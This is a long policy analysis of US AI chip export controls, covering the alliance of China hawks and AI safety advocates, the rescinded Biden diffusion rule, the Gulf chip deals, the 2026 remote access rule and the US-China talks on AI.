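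Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not fit either group. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his warning that the real threat to AI safety is another country setting the global standard, but also cites a Wall Street Journal report that he would lead the proposed talks. He has since argued inside the administration for tougher action on chip smuggling.

### From the think tanks to the Biden White House

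The alliance began before Trump's second term, and some of its tools came from his first. In 2020, his administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, to stop TSMC from selling to Huawei. McGuire was then leading research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. He told The Wire China that his colleagues saw a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and that the first Trump administration had shown how to use it. In 2021, the commission recommended export controls on China.

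Other analysts were reaching the same view at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan worked under him and co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment. In 2021 all four, along with McGuire, joined the Biden administration, taking posts at the NSC and the White House science office. They first planned controls on chipmaking machines and later extended the plan to AI chips. Former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who brought the departments together. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and Matheny left the White House that June, four months before the rule became public.

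Several of them remain in the debate. Matheny runs RAND, a large research organization that has long advised the military. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the main paper on compute governance, was a RAND researcher in 2025. Chhabra heads national security policy at Anthropic (ChinaTalk, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*). He is also a distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution (Chhabra, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025), as is Pottinger.

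CSET supplied detailed plans, and people who could carry them out, to a White House that already wanted to act against China. Trump's first-term officials had acted against Huawei and SMIC, and Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China. These careers therefore do not show that people worried about extinction invented the chip controls.

### The money behind the network

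Much of the funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Reducing catastrophic risks from AI is one of the foundation's main causes, and it was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the $55 million grant that launched CSET in January 2019. Open Philanthropy reports a later grant of $38.9 million, and CSET has put the total at over $100 million.

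The foundation also funded RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during the Biden years. Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot has said that it pursues no particular policy, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and does not direct fellows to particular offices.

ARI belongs to the same network. Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year, $3 million grant for its general expenses, and ARI lists Coefficient Giving among its supporters, along with the Omidyar Network and Carson himself. ARI says its donors have no say in how it operates.

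Coefficient Giving also funds some of the journalism about these connections. Transformer, which published an article describing them and criticizing the idea of a race with China, discloses that the foundation is its main funder. The foundation also supports the Tarbell Center, where the article's writer is a resident journalist. In this case, the funding did not prevent criticism of the funder's own network.

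Critics on the left and the right have objected to the network. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused think tanks linked to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of this money, of pushing the Biden White House toward an arms race. Republican Senator Ted Cruz complained the same year that AI fellows might be shaping federal policy for their organizations' funders.

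The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence for Cruz's suspicion. Documents the newspaper obtained through a freedom-of-information request show that Matheny hired Buchanan through a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. But they also show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so CSET's donor was not paying a White House official. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which later supported the chip controls, but Open Philanthropy made its first CSET grant two years before Anthropic existed, so the grant cannot have been meant to protect that investment. The foundation did gain influence by choosing which experts to support,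 and the Examiner acknowledges that donors often back people who already agree with them.

### Letters, polls and shared credentials

Carson is useful to the alliance because he belongs to both groups. He was under secretary of the Army in the Obama administration before he led ARI, whose ten principles include maintaining America's lead. When Trump approved exports of the H200, Freifeld and Alper opened their story with "China hardliners" attacking the decision. They quoted Carson first and identified him only by his Army post. He warned, as a China hawk might, that China would supply its military with AI built on American chips.

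Safety groups often leave the public argument to people with security credentials. In 2025 ARI publicized a letter in which national security experts urged Congress to pass the GAIN AI Act (MacKenzie, *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*). The next year three conservative groups wrote to House leaders in support of the chip bills that are now set to be added to the defense bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026) reproduces the letter, which its AI policy director, Samuel Hammond, signed with officials of American Compass and Heritage Action. No safety organization signed the letter, which covers weapons, cyber warfare, smuggling and American supply but does not mention loss of control over AI.

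The two sides also share research. Feith, a Trump appointee, defended export controls by telling the Senate how far behind Huawei was. He relied on McGuire for the quality of Huawei's chips and on the Institute for Progress for the quantity. Khan, the former CSET analyst, co-wrote the institute's estimates. Both McGuire and Khan had helped design the controls under Biden.

Republican hawks need arguments that do not sound like attacks on Trump. At the January 2026 hearing, Oren Cass, the chief economist of American Compass, opened by saying that the country should deny its adversaries advanced compute, then said he had copied the passage from Trump's own AI Action Plan. Pottinger blamed the "faulty arguments" that others had put to the administration and suggested that Trump might not know how damaging the sales were. Democrats criticized the decision more directly. Republican members echoed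 the concerns without openly condemning it, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, and Brian Mast praised some of the safeguards in the rule.

ARI uses polls to appeal to the same voters. It headlined one with the claim that Republicans want Trump to negotiate with China on AI, a goal more typical of safety groups than of hawks. An advocacy group's own poll is weak evidence of what voters care about, though it gives Republican lawmakers some political cover. The two groups can work together on smuggling, and the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, an anti-smuggling bill that ARI had endorsed.

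### The hawks' standing inside the administration

When Trump returned to office, Feith, one of the hawks, held one of the most important jobs in chip policy as the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. He led the directorate that had been central to the Biden controls. In April 2025, Trump met Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who wanted him to remove officials she considered disloyal. The White House then fired Feith and at least two other senior NSC officials, Fortune (2025) reported. Jewish Insider's *Top NSC staffers forced out after Trump meeting with Laura Loomer* (2025) added a fourth name, Maggie Dougherty, and cited a report that as many as 10 officials had been forced out. The firings removed the official best placed to argue for the controls, though chips do not seem to have been the reason.

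Other losses followed. Trump removed his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, in May. The administration replaced Feith's old directorate with a supply chain team. In July, the State Department closed the office that had coordinated its work on chips and AI. BIS lost at least 30 percent of the staff who handled export policy and licenses. The Wire China's sources said the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had limited access to his boss, Howard Lutnick. A former State Department official told the publication that decisions had moved to a few people, chiefly Lutnick and David Sacks.

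The hawks' loss of staff hurt the alliance because much of its case is technical. For example, someone has to explain to the president why the H20's memory bandwidth matters even though its total processing performance (TPP) is so low. In August 2025, Trump called the H20 "obsolete", which two analysts recognized as a talking point Nvidia had used in private. Jensen Huang could speak to Trump directly, while the hawks no longer had the staff who would have prepared a reply. They instead objected from outside, in a letter to Lutnick described in Phenomenal World (2025), and put more of their effort into Congress. Feith moved to the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and later testified for the chip bills.

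The hawks regained some ground in 2026, through cabinet secretaries rather than specialist staff. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, reported that Trump had approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on November 5. By their account, Lutnick and Kessler resisted each time. At the November meeting, Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and trade representative Jamieson Greer all favored new controls. Lutnick alone warned that the controls would start a trade war. Even after Trump decided against him, he offered to go away and develop options. The story relies on six unnamed sources, several plainly hostile to Lutnick, and a Commerce spokesperson denied part of it.

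Tighter controls did come later that month. But Political Wire's *Trump Delivers Setback to China Hawks* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Trump also intervened to restore Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, a setback for the China skeptics in his administration. Trump still kept the new restrictions, which Huang's allies had lobbied against for months. On December 2, Rhodium Group described two directions for American policy in *Recursive Self-Denial*, bargaining with China over the controls or enforcing them strictly, and judged a middle path more likely than either.

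Safety advocates have less influence than this partial recovery suggests. In Caputo and Curi's account, the officials who pressed Trump in November talked about smuggling and what China was already doing to the United States. Both groups wanted the same outcome from that meeting, but the officials' arguments gave Trump no reason to worry about AI itself.

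## The case for selling American chips widely, and the end of the diffusion rule

Hawks and safety advocates lost their first big dispute with the second Trump administration over chip sales to countries other than China. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which limited the number of AI chips most of the world could buy. Safety advocates and many hawks wanted Trump to keep it. His technology advisers believed it would send customers to Chinese suppliers. The administration sided with them and dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

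### Three tiers of countries

Since 2023, buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had also needed licenses, because American officials feared that Chinese companies would rent chips abroad or buy them through shell companies. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) reports that after months of negotiation, the Emirati technology company G42 gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner, and the US government let it have Nvidia chips. Biden officials liked the result but could not bargain this way with every buyer, so they drafted standard terms.

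*Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions on AI Technologies* (2025), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could bring in unlimited chips if they certified and reported the shipments. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for them. Every other country was in the middle tier, with a cap on the processing power it could install through 2027. BIS would normally approve license applications until the country reached its cap and refuse them after that.

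The caps were looser than they looked. A middle-tier buyer could order a small quantity each year without a license. Data center operators could also apply to become "validated end users", and Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that their chips would not count toward the host country's cap. This status came in two forms:

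- Universal status was for companies based in the top tier. A single approval let them build anywhere outside the bottom tier, provided they kept at least 75 percent of their computing power in top-tier countries and put no more than 7 percent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home.
- National status was open to middle-tier companies as well. It gave an operator its own allocation in one country, which BIS set so that the operator would stay about one generation behind the most advanced models.

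Applicants had to show that they had no ties to military users and did not depend on certain chips and networking equipment from bottom-tier countries. They also had to report any joint work with organizations based there.

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time, because limits on chips do little to stop a thief from running a stolen model. Companies would need a license to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would presume denial for countries outside the top tier. The threshold would rise as published models improved. Winter-Levy wrote that no existing model reached that threshold in January 2025.

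### What Poland could have bought

Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle tier. Its cap was 790 million TPP. The H100 contains the same processor as the H200 and differs in its memory, so both score 15,824, and the cap works out as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* rounds this figure to 50,000 and explains that a government could double it through an agreement with Washington. The table adds the other routes. Its allocation for a trusted local operator comes from Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, and its last row assumes an American cloud company that owns the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide.

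| Route into Poland | Limit | In H100s | Counts toward the cap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary licenses, all buyers together | 790 million TPP through 2027 | 49,900 | Yes |
| The same, after an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion TPP | 99,800 | Yes |
| Small orders, each buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | No |
| A Polish operator with national status | Its own allocation | up to 320,000 | No |
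| An American company with universal status | 7 percent of its computing power | 70,000 | No |

Thirty Polish universities and firms could each have bought the small-order maximum and together brought in 51,000 chips a year, more than the national cap, without applying for a license. In practice, the rule would have restricted companies that wanted a very large data center and could not or would not meet the American security terms. Winter-Levy similarly argues that only a few countries had both the ambition and the means to build on that scale.

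However, because BIS set the caps in TPP, they would have allowed fewer chips with each new generation. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so Poland's cap would have allowed about 22,000 B200s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* warned that the caps could become obsolete and in some cases defied market logic.

### The argument for selling widely

The chip industry attacked the rule as soon as it came out. Nvidia usually left political statements to trade associations, but in a blog post its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "sweeping overreach" and praised Trump's first term at length (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*). Oracle, which runs data centers around the world, called the rule "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry."

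These companies had sales to protect, but they and the incoming administration also had a substantive argument, based on how computing platforms grow. Programmers write software for the most widely used chips, and that software attracts more buyers. Each Nvidia system sold abroad therefore adds to the advantage the company gets from CUDA and makes the next sale easier. David Sacks argued in May 2025 that spreading a technology fastest and building the largest group of partners "are the keys to winning". He thought the diffusion rule obstructed this with almost 200 pages of regulation, even for close partners. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI who worked with Sacks, wanted broad "partner ecosystems" built on the American AI stack. On this view, the United States wins if most of the world runs its AI on American technology, so each country that does so is a gain, even if it builds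 large data centers of its own.

Jensen Huang made selling American chips widely the first of three principles in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. His second principle, which limits the first, is that America should get the most advanced chips before anyone else and have access to more of them than any other country. Huang therefore accepts that the location of chips matters, but he disagrees with the diffusion rule's defenders about how large a share the rest of the world can safely have.

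Opponents of the rule also predicted that buyers would turn to China. A company in Brazil or Indonesia that found the American process slow could go to Huawei, Alibaba or Tencent, and once its engineers had learned Chinese software, Nvidia would struggle to win the company back. If buyers in enough countries switched, Huawei would gain the money and experience it needed to compete everywhere.

The revenue argument is that chip companies need sales of current chips to pay for designing the next generation, which costs billions of dollars. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, as saying that for decades Washington used a "sliding scale" that kept the best technology at home and let companies sell older products abroad. This was partly to keep foreign rivals from taking over the market and the income that pays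 for research. Thompson was defending H200 sales to China, but his reasoning is easier to accept for sales to Poland or Brazil, because Washington is not worried about their armed forces.

The complaint about allies does not depend on a forecast. The rule put 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27 in the middle tier, along with India, Israel, Switzerland and Mexico. Rhodium Group objected that this split the EU's internal market, because a company could build freely in Germany but would face a cap in neighboring Poland. A government that had bought American weapons and sent troops to fight beside Americans could reasonably ask why it faced a quota.

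The case for selling American chips widely did not at first extend to China. Phenomenal World notes that when the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China the leading American chips. The administration later used much the same reasoning to approve sales there.

### Why the answer depends on when superhuman AI arrives

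A chip bought today will be outdated in perhaps five years, but a country whose engineers have learned Nvidia's software may remain a customer for decades. Someone who expects AI to surpass people at most work within five years will care mainly about who has the chips during that time, because they expect AI to have remade the world by 2040. Keeping long-term customers will matter more to someone who expects AI to develop more like electricity or the internet.

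Sacks has moved toward the view that AI will advance more slowly. In May 2025 he accepted the AI companies' forecasts of human-level AI within Trump's term, which critics could cite against his position. That August he wrote on X that predictions of a sudden leap to superintelligence had been wrong, because the leading models were performing at similar levels instead of one pulling ahead. This made his position more consistent, but his evidence does not settle how fast AI is advancing, since models at similar levels may all be improving quickly. And if every country can get roughly equal models, the number of chips each has to run them on matters more, as supporters of export controls argue.

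### The replies

On May 14, 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered Sacks claim by claim in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*. He thinks superintelligence will probably be a catastrophe if anyone builds it before learning how to control it. But he wrote for people who want America to win the AI race, and argued that they were defeating their own goal. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to his arguing on their terms.

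On revenue, Zvi, who disclosed that he owned Nvidia shares, answered that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, at a good profit, to American and allied buyers. He argued that a cap on Malaysia would change who got the chips but hardly reduce Nvidia's income or the money available for research. He also suggested that the government buy any unsold chips. His argument is convincing as long as TSMC's capacity limits sales. It is less convincing over ten years, because TSMC and the memory makers decide how many factories to build according to the demand they expect, and permanent caps on most of the world would lower that demand.

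He also argued that winning depends on having the computing power, not on selling the most chips. A country that gives up its lead in computing power to protect its lead in chipmaking, in his view, has nothing left to protect. He still wanted American software to spread as widely as possible, but he argued that this does not require large data centers in Brazil, because customers there can use an American model that runs in Texas.

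American companies in the AI stack do not all gain from the same sales. When Trump approved H200 sales to China, executives at leading American AI companies told Albergotti they feared that Chinese firms running on Nvidia chips would compete with them in other countries. David Feith later voiced the same fear to the Senate.

Zvi thinks AI has little lock-in. He argues that users can switch models in an afternoon, and that AI itself will make it easier to move software from one chip to another. He is plainly right about models. Albergotti gives more weight to CUDA. He contrasts it with solar panels, where nothing kept customers with the American pioneers once cheaper Chinese products arrived.

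But if lock-in is strong, buyers have a reason to avoid it. Phenomenal World, which is critical of both American and Chinese ambitions, argues that poorer countries will get leased access to AI platforms but little of the know-how that helped China catch up. When Howard Lutnick said that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to its technology, Chinese officials told the developers to stop buying the H20. Few countries have a domestic chip industry to turn to, but any government that hears this argument will understand that the policy is meant to make it dependent.

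The claim about Huawei had the least evidence behind it in 2025. According to Winter-Levy, Biden officials had debated the danger for a year and found no sign that China could export AI chips in large numbers. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data center outside China with its own advanced chips, and Chinese companies were smuggling in American chips because they could not get enough at home. Zvi added that every chip Huawei did sell abroad would be one fewer for Chinese AI developers, so Americans should welcome the sale. G42's history also counts against the claim, because when faced with American restrictions, the company got rid of Huawei equipment to qualify for Nvidia's.

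Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Albergotti that Huawei's chips were "lousy" because the first Trump administration had used export controls to stop TSMC from making them. An Nvidia spokesman replied that Biden's controls had only fueled foreign competitors. Both effects are possible, since losing TSMC made Huawei's chips worse, while losing access to Nvidia's chips gave Chinese customers a reason to buy Huawei's anyway. Winter-Levy accepted that America's leverage would shrink as China learned to make advanced chips in volume. The Huawei argument may therefore have been premature, and it will get stronger if Chinese production exceeds what Chinese companies need.

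Zvi conceded that Poland, Portugal and Mexico probably belonged in or near the top tier, and that a simpler rule was possible. But he found it odd that an administration putting tariffs on allies would cite their feelings, and he noted that officials who spoke of trusted partners usually meant the Gulf states.

### Who defended the rule

Both wings of the alliance supported the rule at first. The House Select Committee on China wrote to the Biden administration on January 2, 2025, encouraging it to go ahead with the rule, and the Wall Street Journal article by Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger praised the approach. Anthropic was still defending the rule at the end of April. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential to competing with China and reducing smuggling, and asked the administration to keep and strengthen it.

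Some Republicans who were tough on China opposed the diffusion rule. In April 2025, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who later sponsored a bill to block advanced chip sales to China, led a group of Republican senators who asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule, partly because they feared buyers would turn to Chinese substitutes. This was consistent with wanting to isolate China, since that requires allies, and capping chip sales to allies is a poor way to win their support. For someone whose main worry is the spread of dangerous AI, a cap on Poland has some value even if no chip ever leaves Poland, because it limits the number of places where anyone could train a very powerful model. The rule served both purposes, but hawks found it easiest to give up the caps on allies, which only safety advocates had their own reason to want.

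### The rescission

BIS announced on May 13, 2025, that it was rescinding the diffusion rule. According to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, officials would not enforce the rule, and BIS would later issue a formal notice and a replacement. BIS gave no date for either. The formal notice took 18 months. Until then, the rule remained in the regulations, and companies guessed which parts still reflected official policy.

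BIS issued three documents the same day, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One was a policy statement about chips used to train AI models, another advised exporters on how to avoid selling to smugglers, and the third concerned Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS reasoned that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been made in violation of American export controls, so anyone who used them risked breaking General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in goods tied to a violation. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, the guidance effectively bans both Americans and foreigners from using, selling, financing or servicing these chips.

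This was a clear example of the American AI stack policy, since it made American chips easier to buy and Huawei's chips legally risky. Zvi pointed out that if the warning worked, China would keep all of Huawei's chips for itself. That would increase Nvidia's market share but undermine efforts to limit China's computing power.

### The Gulf deals

Trump announced chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE the same week. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55* (2025) reported that the UAE could receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and American companies building data centers in the country would get the rest. G42 then announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest AI infrastructure project in the world at the time. In Saudi Arabia, the new state-backed company Humain would start with 18,000 Blackwell chips, and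 AMD also announced a partnership with it.

The UAE figures show how much the rescission changed. If the chips were B200s, one year's maximum would be 18 billion TPP, about 23 times what the diffusion rule allowed a middle-tier country through 2027 under ordinary licenses. The special status for trusted operators would not have allowed that many chips either. G42's share would have used up the allocation for a trusted local operator in about 17 months. To place the first year's 400,000 chips in the UAE under the 7 percent limit, the American companies would together have needed the equivalent of 5.7 million worldwide.

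Supporters of the deals had two good arguments. Gulf money would go into American AI companies when it might otherwise have gone to China, the largest source of revenue for both Gulf countries. The Gulf also had electricity to spare, while American data centers were waiting for power. Zvi replied that Washington could fix the power shortage by making it easier to build power plants, and that the Gulf states were small markets, had close ties to China, and would use the chips as leverage over the United States. The Center for AI Safety noted the concern that the sales would weaken America's lead in computing power, but said that nobody could judge their overall effect while the terms were unclear.

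Export licenses for Nvidia and another American chipmaker, Cerebras, required the UAE to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, Tom's Hardware later reported. Both administrations used access to chips as a bargaining tool, Biden's to get G42 away from Huawei and Trump's to raise investment. This is in some tension with the idea that the world should get American chips as quickly as possible.

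### The search for a replacement

The administration's first steps after May 2025 promoted exports but did not replace the limits in the diffusion rule. An executive order that July directed the Commerce Department to help companies sell complete packages of American AI, and the department opened a program to do so in October, as Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* describes. The department did not ask for proposals until April 2026, in its *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), and gave groups of companies until the end of June to apply. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports Standards Financing to New Global Strategies* quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying that several federal agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, and a new World Bank fund had started programs to finance poorer countries' purchases.

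By the spring of 2026, officials were discussing a draft with limits based on the size of the order instead of the buyer's country, Tom's Hardware reported. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s, a newer Blackwell product, would get quick approval. Larger orders would need advance permission, disclosures about the buyer's business and possibly inspections. A company that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have to give Washington security assurances. Commerce confirmed that it was considering making the Gulf approach standard but denied any return to the diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". The draft was harsher on countries such as Japan and Germany than the diffusion rule, which had let them buy without limit. Tom's Hardware calculated that matching investments would double the price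 of the chips, but this overstates the burden because the buyer would own what it invested in.

The rule BIS finally issued had a different design. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had described a "cut-down" diffusion rule that industry might see as early as September 2026. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* later reported that the work was almost done and might help the department answer its critics. The rule came out in mid-November and took effect on November 19, days after Huang's resignation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal around him. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, linked the rule to the scandal through Megaspeed, a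 Singapore data center company suspected of renting American chips to Chinese customers. The earlier reports show that officials had been working on the rule for months, so the scandal probably had more effect on when it was issued than on whether it was.

The BIS interim final rule mainly targets remote access. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. The new rule partly keeps that principle but restricts exports of the hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license for any advanced chip that it knows will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is only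 about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across them. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that new restrictions would focus on Thailand and Malaysia, so smugglers had a year and a half of warning. BIS also restored the license requirements that applied before the diffusion rule. Those requirements already covered the Gulf.

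The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which fits the reports that Lutnick had resisted new controls. "Super intelligence" in the title is the administration's new official term for AI and does not mean that BIS has adopted the safety advocates' forecasts.

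The same rule formally abolished most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, the part closest to safety advocates' concerns. It kept the claim that American export law covers advanced chips made with American technology anywhere in the world. No country, including Poland, now has a cap. Hawks got the protections against diversion that they had wanted from the diffusion rule, without the quotas on allies that had divided them. Safety advocates got those protections too, but no limit on how much computing power a friendly government can build. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment, and Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million TPP threshold to be one of their main objections.

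## Objections to the alliance from within the safety movement

A day after BIS issued its remote access rule in November 2026, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and acting against the "common understandings" between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Some people who fear advanced AI as much as any safety advocate think this kind of reaction is the main drawback of working with the hawks. They want the two countries to agree on limits and doubt that China will accept them from a country trying to keep it behind. Others object mainly to the campaign's language, either because companies use it to argue against safety rules at home or because it presupposes that somebody has to win.

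### Why controls might prevent an agreement

Some effective altruists argue that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is close and nobody knows how to control it, the American and Chinese governments should both stop developing it. They say each will stop only if it believes the other will too, and that denying China chips signals that Washington means to win in the field where the two most need to trust each other. In their view, the controls make sense only to someone confident that an American superintelligence would turn out well. When the socialist magazine Jacobin made an early version of this complaint, some effective altruists disputed its claim that the controls had damaged supply chains but agreed that they had raised tensions.

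The critics also argue that the better the controls work, the more an American president would give up by signing a treaty with China. China is unlikely to sign anything that leaves it permanently behind, since its official history dwells on a century of humiliation by technologically stronger powers. A treaty would therefore need the same compute ceiling for both countries. If that ceiling were today's American level, compute at the frontier grew fourfold a year, and the United States had ten times as much as China, American labs would have to hold their compute constant for about 20 months while Chinese labs caught up. If the United States had only twice as much, the wait would be six months.

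The critics cite the Cold War, arguing that the superpowers limited their nuclear arsenals only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The 1972 agreement that capped missile launchers did come near parity, but in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, the two countries set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A country that is ahead may agree to reduce the risk of accidents long before it accepts a cap on its own weapons.

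Supporters of the controls reply that China is willing to negotiate because the United States has a lead. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, made this claim during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Bessent has an obvious interest in believing it, but it is compatible with the critics' argument, because a lead can make the weaker country willing to negotiate while making the stronger one less willing to give anything up.

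Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether chips will keep their value as a bargaining asset. It argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint, and it recommends adding other controls, such as checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud. If the value of chips is falling, Washington has a reason to bargain soon. But Bessent has described the ban on anything better than the H200 as a "very firm line", which suggests that the ban is not open to negotiation.

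Controls might also help verify a treaty, because inspectors could use chip tracking to check compliance. This answers only part of the objection, since tracking devices that the US government puts in exported chips would give it information about Chinese data centers but give China none about American ones.

### The official talks of 2026

Export controls do not seem to have made cooperation between the US and China impossible. The two governments talked about AI throughout 2026, a year that began with a concession on chips, the January rule on H200 sales, and ended with new restrictions.

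After the May summit, China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, before the White House formally announced it (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai considered the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, had supported putting AI on the agenda because people anywhere can misuse a model, whichever country built it. It also called skepticism about official talks appropriate. In July Beijing denounced the chip measures in the defense bill, but planning for the dialogue continued. Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical discussions instead of political ones.

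The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at their Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, quoted alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), makes the same commitments but calls the technology AI.

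In its account of a speech Bessent gave on November 10, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent was more ambitious and expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

The remote access rule followed on November 16. Chinese officials had been objecting to chip policy all along. Four days earlier, when a reporter asked about H200s at a Chinese university, a spokeswoman had condemned American "overstretching" of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). The ministry now promised "necessary measures" in response to the rule. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on November 19 as planned,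 and the mood was warm, with a brief hug (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

These agreements lack detail. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work. Two days before the summit, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Both governments had also promised another session of the dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether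 one took place apart from the summit.

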